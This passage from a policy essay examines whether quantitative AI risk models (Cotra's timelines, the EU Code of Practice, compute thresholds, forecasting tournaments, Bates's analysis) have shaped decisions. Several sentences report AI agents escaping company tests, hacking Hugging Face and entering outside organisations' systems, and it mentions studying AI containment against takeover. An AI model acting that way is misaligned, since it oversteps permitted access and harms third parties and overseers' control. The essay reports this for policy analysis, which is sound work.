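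Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had been producing its own forecasting models for years, including Carlsmith's report. The most elaborate was a 2020 model of when AI would be able to transform the economy, built by Cotra, who worked there at the time. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs before adulthood, and the highest was the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, so Cotra gave each a weight. The model then projected how much computation developers could afford each year, based on trends in spending, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms. The probability that transformative AI would be possible by a given year was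 the total weight of the estimates that developers could afford by then, and it reached 50% around 2050.

A date like that could reasonably change what a foundation funds and how fast it spends its endowment. For example, funding doctorates that lead to useful research in ten years makes sense if the danger is thirty years away, but very little sense if it is five years away.

Cotra's model cannot explain why Open Philanthropy began funding the field. The foundation made AI risk a priority in 2016, when its head, Holden Karnofsky, judged that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to set up a policy research centre at Georgetown University. All of this came before Cotra's model. If a rough 10% was enough to justify entering the field, a careful model that put the odds higher could only confirm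 the decision. The later models may have influenced the size and mix of grants, but the public record does not tie any particular grant to them. The clearest influence of Cotra's model is on another model, GATE.

### Why the models are so little used

Anthropic's own explanation is missing data, and it has considerable merit. The company's 2024 laboratory trial had eight participants and found no uplift, though even those without AI did surprisingly well. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it. The company was helping to pay for a larger trial. But missing data explains only the lack of *confident* numbers. Righetti had little more data and still produced an estimate with a wide range, and that range alone is enough to show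 that some precautions are worth their cost.

The cost of modelling explains much less. SaferAI's survey of experts on ransomware cost $10,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier AI systems. The survey also took eight weeks, which is more of an obstacle when new systems come out every few months. Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every release.

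Commercial incentives are harder to weigh. Ho and Berg point out that developers have a reason to test too little or report less than they find, because a worrying result means extra safeguards and delay. The decision on Opus 4 is a counterexample, since Anthropic accepted the extra burden even though its own number would have allowed it not to. The later dispute over 1.97 and 2 shows why a company might still avoid numerical limits on risk, because outsiders can check a number much more easily than a rating of "low".

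Fear of liability is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In one case, legal exposure seems to have had the opposite effect. Companies that sell shares to the public have to warn investors about risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that it had met its threshold, so the public learned of it from the filing. In an earlier amendment to the same filing, the company had admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards.

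Secrecy hides some of the evidence. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with the law. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of research, saying it could help other developers move faster. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that the company could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR but removed nothing. Redaction can explain why outsiders have not seen the probabilistic model behind the Opus 4 tests, but it is not evidence that the company based any decision on the model. Under the current policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, so a large number of people will know if a risk calculation ever determines a launch decision.

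## Have governments acted on such models?

The European Commission's AI Office is one of the few outside bodies that can demand to see a company's private risk assessments. It enforces the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms specific to those models. Most of these developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

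### The EU's Code of Practice

CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up, called the Code's chapter on safety and security the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from these developers. The text, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, sets out a procedure that signatories must complete before releasing a model:

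1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.
2. Model each risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", then estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The Code allows the estimates in the second step to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so this step does not require a formal quantitative model, even though it sounds as if it does. One of the Code's examples of an adequate estimate is a score such as "moderate", and another combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. On the scale of influence, the Code reaches the requirement rung for risk modelling in general, but not for quantitative models.

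The third step further limits the effect of an estimate. Signatories must sort their models into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may add risk estimates. Suppose a company estimates that its model has a 1% chance of causing €100 billion of damage in a year, but capability tests put the model in a tier that the company treats as acceptable. The company has to take the estimate into account, leave a safety margin and justify its criteria. But it doesn't have to stop at any particular figure, because it writes the criteria itself. Touzet and colleagues sketched a different arrangement for SaferAI, in which independent experts would audit developers' models and regulators would compare the results with limits they had set beforehand, which raises the question of who has the right to set them.

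The Code requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This forecast is closer to Cotra's model of AI timelines than to a model of harm.

Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each AI model, explaining in detail why its risks are acceptable, what could invalidate that judgement and how they decided to proceed. If a quantitative risk model influenced a release, the AI Office could therefore have a record of it, though EU confidentiality rules would probably keep that record from the public.

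Murray and colleagues explain that SaferAI designed its modelling method to cover the Code's four compulsory risks. SaferAI has also worked with the Commission and with government AI safety institutes, so officials may well know its models, but the first enforcement cases have not started from them.

### Enforcement after the incidents

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model restricted or recalled. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions with developers. Even so, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic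 risk.

By then, AI agents had broken out of companies' tests. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. When a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could recall AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

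According to Euronews' reporting, recounted by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Officials have not described asking for a probability of harm.

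On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already called the case the first test of the rules. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Signatories of the Code have also agreed that they should assess risks throughout development, including before a model goes on sale. If the Commission finds a failure, it will have to explain what an adequate assessment would have contained, which could give "state of the art"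 its first official meaning.

Regulators can reasonably start with incidents. An escape from a test shows that a company's controls failed, and keeping test systems off the internet costs little compared with the damage they could do, so that precaution is worth taking at almost any plausible probability of harm. A risk model would be much more useful in deciding whether to recall an AI system. If withdrawing the system for three months cost its users and developer €5 billion and halved the risk of a €100 billion loss, the break-even probability would be 10%, and serious estimates could easily fall on either side of that.

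The AI Office does collect material that could be used in such a model. At a meeting of the Act's advisory forum in November, it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. In an open letter, three civil society groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to go further by checking developers' claims about computing power and test results.

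### The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

The AI Act also defines which models are advanced enough for these duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in SB 53.

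Neither threshold came with a risk calculation. In late 2023 the Commission explained that 10^25 covered the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Biden's order gave no derivation for 10^26, which was above the estimated training compute of any model then available. The largest training run at the start of GATE's simulation, at about 5 × 10^25, fell between the two thresholds.

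The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter judged the threshold by how many models it covered. They had assumed the chapter would bind only about 5–15 companies. In a statement accompanying the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding others based on models' abilities.

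To derive a threshold from risk, an analyst would estimate how the probability of harm rises with training compute, then find the point at which assessing a model is worth the cost. If an assessment costs $5 million and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 billion loss, it is worthwhile once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.5%. The threshold would be the amount of compute at which a typical model reaches that probability.

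A threshold derived this way might move in the opposite direction from what the drafters wanted. Suppose algorithms improve threefold every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. After three years, developers need only 1/27 of the computing power to get the same ability, so about 4 × 10^23 calculations would do what used to take 10^25. The threshold should fall to that level if a given ability stays equally dangerous, but it should rise as the best models improve if defenders catch up with old abilities and only the newest ones are dangerous. A risk model might not settle which is true, but officials using one would have to state which they assume.

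### What Congress asked for in 2022

The US Congress came closer than the EU to requiring numerical risk estimates. In December 2022 it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. It called for separate estimates of how likely each major threat was and how much harm it would do, where such estimates were feasible and credible.

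The department and its disaster agency, FEMA, commissioned the work from RAND, a research organisation. RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline. The assessment covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Scientists can use craters, telescope surveys and old ash deposits to estimate how often impacts and eruptions happen, but RAND gave no comparable probability for an AI catastrophe. It treated AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, and stressed how uncertain the risk was.

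The Act required a probability estimate, but the words "feasible and credible" left a loophole. The resulting assessment gave no probability of an AI catastrophe for later decisions to use.

A probability for AI might not have changed the strategy that the Act also called for, which was to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. People who have lost their food, water and power need much the same help whether the cause was a cyberattack or a volcano. A probability would matter more in deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, but the Act did not tie the assessment to any such decision. The Act also called for a new assessment only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI.

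### The UK's risk register

The British government publishes rough numbers for uncertain dangers. Its National Risk Register plots threats, from pandemics to cyberattacks, by likelihood and impact. Touzet and colleagues use it as an example of semi-quantitative estimation, in which analysts attach numbers to categories such as "catastrophic". The register lists the chance of a pandemic within five years as 5–25%, for instance, and its impact as in the highest category.

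AI itself has no position on the chart. The 2023 register listed it among "chronic" risks, which develop over a long time, and discussed them in words. The government has since moved these risks to a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. An attack that uses AI could still affect the position of a threat already on the chart.

Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism show how. The register assesses deliberate attacks over two years. Righetti put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% without the AI system in the scenario and 1.05% with it, or about 0.3% and 2.1% over two years. The register's second-lowest band of likelihood runs from 0.2% to 1%, and the next from 1% to 5%. The AI would therefore move the threat up by one band. (This is only a rough comparison, because Righetti's model covers the whole world and the register covers harm to the UK.)

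Each likelihood band on the chart has an upper limit five times its lower limit, so a threat can double in likelihood and stay in the same band. This is precise enough for emergency planners to decide which disasters to prepare for, but too coarse for choosing between a safeguard that would cut the risk by a quarter and one that would cut it by half.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

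In September 2026 President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

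None of these layers includes a numerical risk limit. An auditor can report that a company's filters work as intended, but without a limit, the auditor has no standard for judging whether the remaining danger is small enough. Murray and colleagues cite such a limit from aviation. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so a design with a calculated rate of three in a billion does not meet the requirement.

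The accord creates no new regulatory duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the internal controls were due by the end of January 2027. Those standards could still include a risk limit, but the accord does not call for one.

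Incidents had a clearer influence on the accord's text. Under the accord, companies should make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to earlier disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. According to The Next Web, they promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits. A company could keep every promise in both agreements without calculating the probability of any harm, so neither agreement requires a quantitative risk model.

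### Expert reports

Governments seeking expert advice on AI risk have mostly received reviews of the evidence. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about thirty countries support. It brings together research on what AI can do, how it could cause harm and how well safeguards work, but does not calculate the total risk.

Some advice borrows the structure of a risk model. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, draws on workshops with more than 300 people. It takes a formula familiar in national security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and uses it mainly to organise its recommendations. For example, restricting access to dangerous models reduces the threat, and better public health plans reduce the consequences.

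It also recommends policies that would be useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much more powerful. This makes sense for cheap measures, such as giving agencies more technical staff, which are probably worth their cost in either case. It helps less with an expensive measure that is only worthwhile if AI becomes very dangerous, because officials then have to decide how likely that is, even if they never write down a number.

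The Federation also tells policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a claim about risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. An official could answer these questions about the value of information without a formal model, if someone had first specified which decision the evidence might change.

### AI 2027 and its forecasting model

*AI 2027*, a story published by the non-profit AI Futures Project in April 2025, has probably reached more senior readers than any formal model of AI risk. It describes in detail how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the resulting AI, which kills almost everyone in one of the two endings. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it.

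The forecasting model behind the scenario estimated when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers. One version started with the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, and projected how quickly that length would double. It used a Monte Carlo simulation to allow for uncertainty. In some runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

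This assumption has a strange effect. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and AI needs eight doublings to match the best programmers. The total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) ≈ 26 months

If AI started out a thousand times less capable, and so needed ten more doublings, the total would rise only to 38 months. The same change would add almost four years if every doubling took 4.5 months. With shrinking doubling times, the sum can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings AI needs. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on what AI can do today. A physicist who writes under the name titotal made this criticism in June 2025, along with several others. The model's builders accepted some of the criticisms and in December released a replacement that put full automation of programming several years later.

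The correction mattered to people who follow AI forecasts closely, but by then readers had already seen the scenario. They could follow the story and judge whether each step seemed plausible without opening the model. Vance's remark counts as a citation of the scenario, but he did not mention the forecasting model or connect either of them to a decision. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if necessary, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. He could not have found the answer in the forecasting model, because it calculated when AI would reach certain abilities, not what the United States would lose by pausing or how China would respond.

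## Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Governments may have good reason to ignore some of these estimates. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such estimate has a basis strong enough to justify government action. They think the forecasts may still help companies and other private decision-makers, and they accept governments using forecasts of less extreme outcomes, such as AI's effects on the economy. So their argument applies to Carlsmith's chain and to the extinction risks in Jones's models, but much less to SaferAI's models of cybercrime.

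A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer can look at past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these is good evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Splitting the question into steps, as Carlsmith did, helps with some of them, such as how companies respond to commercial incentives, where there is plenty of evidence. But it doesn't help with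 the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most uncertain.

Deduction works reasonably well for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of technology and politics. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, this doesn't help estimate whether people could control such an AI.

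That leaves forecasters' judgement. A good track record would be a reason to trust it, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record means much for very rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always gives the true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G under a standard scoring rule. G could therefore rate a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, ten thousand times too high, without the error showing in G's track record.

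A better-designed test would need far fewer forecasts. In this example, F and G answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. But such a test might only show who forecasts rare earthquakes or coups well, and that skill might not carry over to AI.

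Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people could reject. If a government banned developers from releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download, the ban would burden the developers and their users, and the government would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's estimate of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the existential risk is negligible.

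### Inaction needs a probability too

Aryeh Englander, one of MTAIR's leaders, asked in a comment on the essay whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. Englander agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

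The break-even formula makes Englander's point more precise. If a precaution breaks even at a risk of 0.2%, an official who accepts it is implicitly assuming that the risk is higher, and one who rejects it because of its cost is assuming, on no better evidence, that the risk is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for bans but less convincing for public spending on research, and it does not account for people who never agreed to bear the risk of someone else's AI system.

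Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, just vaguer ones. "Negligible" could mean one in a million to one reader and 1% to another. Readers can also see how opinion changes when forecasts are numerical. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, articles and official statements ranged from calling an invasion a "distinct possibility" to denying that one would happen. The forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% two weeks before the invasion. Anyone can look up that record when deciding how much to trust the platform's later forecasts.

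Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in this way. Hickman's argument is much stronger for events that might come before a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with it there. Hickman also thought the exact spread of forecasts mattered less than what level of risk a policymaker would find unacceptable, which is right for a yes-or-no decision.

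But numbers can mislead people who don't know how to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who put the chance of AI doom at 15% and called that optimistic.

Another commenter raised what may be a more serious problem for policy. An overall probability of catastrophe includes the effect of whatever people will do to prevent it, so it doesn't measure how much any particular policy would help. An analyst can calculate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A single overall probability is therefore a poor guide to choosing a policy, but the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities were useless here, since forecasters can estimate the risk with and without a specific policy.

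### What the forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence on how far informed people disagree comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much, even though participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other.

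The organisers then had 22 people who disagreed about AI work on the question together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The gap is wider than it would be in a random sample because the organisers chose people who disagreed. But it persisted through the collaboration, and much of it came from general views of how the world works rather than from anything specific to AI.

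By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists 24.6%. Later surveys had a more mixed record:

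| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | It did |
| The same | Specialists, 2022 | 8.6% | It did |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on the hacking benchmark Cybench in 2025 | The same respondents | 62% | 82% |
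| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | The same respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its rating for weapons risks to "high" in 2025 | The same respondents | 30% | It did |
| Share of novices who complete three virus-related laboratory tasks with AI | 77 experts and superforecasters, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the forecasts by the 421 respondents. Most of them were already worried about AI and expected fast progress, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half.

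Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, but in the laboratory trial they overestimated how much it would help beginners. A risk model needs estimates of both. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 6.6% of the novices with only the internet finished the tasks, slightly more than in the group with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group with AI. The trial used AI systems from mid-2025, so its result may no longer hold.

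So far, the results don't show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Specialists did better on the four AI questions, but those all depend on the speed of AI progress, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Using AI systems as forecasters would raise the same problem. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) questions a claim from July that AI had caught up with superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Even if the claim is right, success on questions with known answers would be weak evidence that AI can estimate the risk of extinction.

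Many forecasters link risk to the speed of AI progress, which gives an indirect reason to think that the low estimates should rise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI. In mid-2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Anyone who accepts those two figures and has underestimated AI's abilities should now be closer to 10% than before.

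Forecasters still seem to expect too little of AI. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes people. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

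### Six uncertain factors

Many risk models multiply several uncertain numbers. Righetti's model of bioterrorism, for example, has six factors. The uncertainty in the result depends heavily on how the factors are related. Suppose an analyst knows each of six factors only to within a tenfold range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above, and that each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

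Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives a range of a million to one. That is far too wide if the factors are independent, because all six will almost never be at the same extreme at once. The logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of

σ = ln 10 / (2 × 1.645) = 0.70

Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The logarithm of the product therefore has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.70, or 1.71, which gives

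90% range of the product = 10^√6 ≈ 280-fold

mean / median = e^(1.71²/2) ≈ 4.3

The mean is above the median because the product can be much too high but can't fall below zero. More than half of the mean comes from the worst 5% of cases.

If the factors tend to rise and fall together, their errors cancel out less often. With the same correlation between the logarithms of every pair of factors, the variance of the product's logarithm is multiplied by 1 + 5 × the correlation:

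| Correlation between each pair | 90% range of the product | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280-fold | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 2,900-fold | 19 |
| 0.5 | 38,000-fold | 170 |
| 1 | 1,000,000-fold | 6,800 |

Suppose the median estimate of the yearly damage is $1 billion. If the six factors are independent, the 90% range runs from about $60 million to $17 billion and the mean is $4.3 billion. A safeguard that halves the damage for $20 billion a year would then cost far more than it saves. If the correlation between the factors is 0.5, the mean is about $170 billion and the same safeguard saves about $85 billion a year. About 94% of that mean comes from the worst 5% of cases, which the analyst probably knows least about. The six estimates and their ranges are the same in both cases, so an analyst who reports only those leaves out the correlation, which determines whether the safeguard is worth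 buying.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Lognormal factors suit quantities such as the number of attackers or deaths, but Carlsmith's chain multiplies probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* bases an argument on that limit. A low answer for one step can lower the product more than a high answer can raise it. If someone gives 60% for each of six steps, the product is 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while changing it to 100% only raises it to 7.8%.

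Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of blogs and forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, adapted to the Future Fund's contest. A conventional calculation from the answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

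That figure is a geometric mean of odds, which gives much more weight to low results than an ordinary average does, so it is the wrong average for a decision based on expected cost. If the risk of a $100 billion loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the probability of the loss is about 10% and the expected loss is about $10 billion. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%. An insurer that used it to set a price would collect $1.6 billion for a policy that costs it $10 billion on average. Bates's own simulations had an ordinary average of about 9.6%. The Future Fund offered $1.5 million for moving its estimate below 3%, so the choice of average could have decided whether that prize was awarded. Bates argued that readers should pay attention to the whole distribution instead of either average. That is good advice, but a funder that has to act before learning more still needs the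 ordinary average.

The other main objection is that the simulations mix answers from different people. Suppose one expert gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. The first thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and the second thinks it is 94%, so they average 47%. If a simulation draws each step from either expert at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasts combine optimistic and pessimistic answers in a way that neither expert would. If the two disagree because one is generally more hopeful about technology, the mixing removes a real correlation between each person's answers.

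After a commenter suggested a check, Bates instead multiplied together each respondent's own six answers. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates considered the error tolerable given how uncertain everything was, but 17.3% is close to the 18.7% that the essay set out to challenge. Englander and colleagues found much the same with Carlsmith's reviewers, whose average hardly changed.

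The method also assumes that catastrophe requires every step to happen. Bates got a similar geometric mean with four steps instead of six, but the four-step version makes the same assumption. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses the limits of such "linear" models. Putting a range around each probability doesn't account for routes to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

Bates's best point is that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which could be worth a lot. Suppose the same two possibilities, 0.1% and 20%, apply to a $10 trillion loss, and a precaution that halves the risk costs $200 billion. At the average risk of about 10%, the precaution is worth buying. A study that revealed the true risk in advance would save the $200 billion in half of cases, though the low risk would then not be halved, so the study would be worth up to about $97 billion.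 Bates suggested studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, because answers to that question best separated the low-risk results from the high-risk ones. No study would settle that question completely, so the real value would be lower than $97 billion.

### When imprecision defeats a decision

Some choices don't need an estimate of the overall risk. If two safeguards against the same danger cost the same, the better one is whichever reduces the risk more, whether the danger's probability is 0.1% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to estimates of existential risk don't affect that comparison, though someone still has to find out how well each safeguard works.

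The overall risk matters in deciding whether to buy a safeguard at all. US agencies value a life at $10 million. At that value, halving a 0.12% risk of death is worth $6,000 per person, and halving a 20% risk is worth far more. This calculation assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, and ignores that it might be decades away. So the sceptics and the worried group should both accept a safeguard that halves the risk for $1,000 per person. Their disagreement, which four months of argument did not settle in the larger tournament, does not affect that choice.

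The two groups should disagree about paying $1,000 for a weaker safeguard. If it removes only a thousandth of the risk, it is worth about $12 per person to the sceptics and $2,000 to the worried group. Both groups' estimates could also be far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. If the true risk is one in a million, even halving it is worth only $5 per person.

Probabilities are therefore too imprecise to settle a decision when the break-even probability is inside the range of serious estimates and nobody can narrow the range in time. A long ban on open releases of AI models could easily be such a case. The ban would impose a large burden, partly on people who reject the forecasts. Nobody has measured how much of the risk it would remove, and track records can't yet show which forecasters to believe. A government might still choose the ban, but it could not honestly claim that the estimates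 alone justified it.

When there is time to gather evidence, it can narrow disagreements that argument has not. Before the laboratory trial, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%. After they saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates were much closer together. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what a future trial would have to find to change their minds. If it found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That would change the decision about a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.5%.

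## Did the social cost of carbon change US regulation?

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the estimated money value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. In 2006 the agency that sets US fuel economy standards judged the SCC too uncertain to use, because published estimates differed so widely. It finished a rule for light trucks without putting any value on carbon, which in effect valued emissions cuts at zero. A federal appeals court sent the rule back. The judges accepted that the estimates varied, but held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero".

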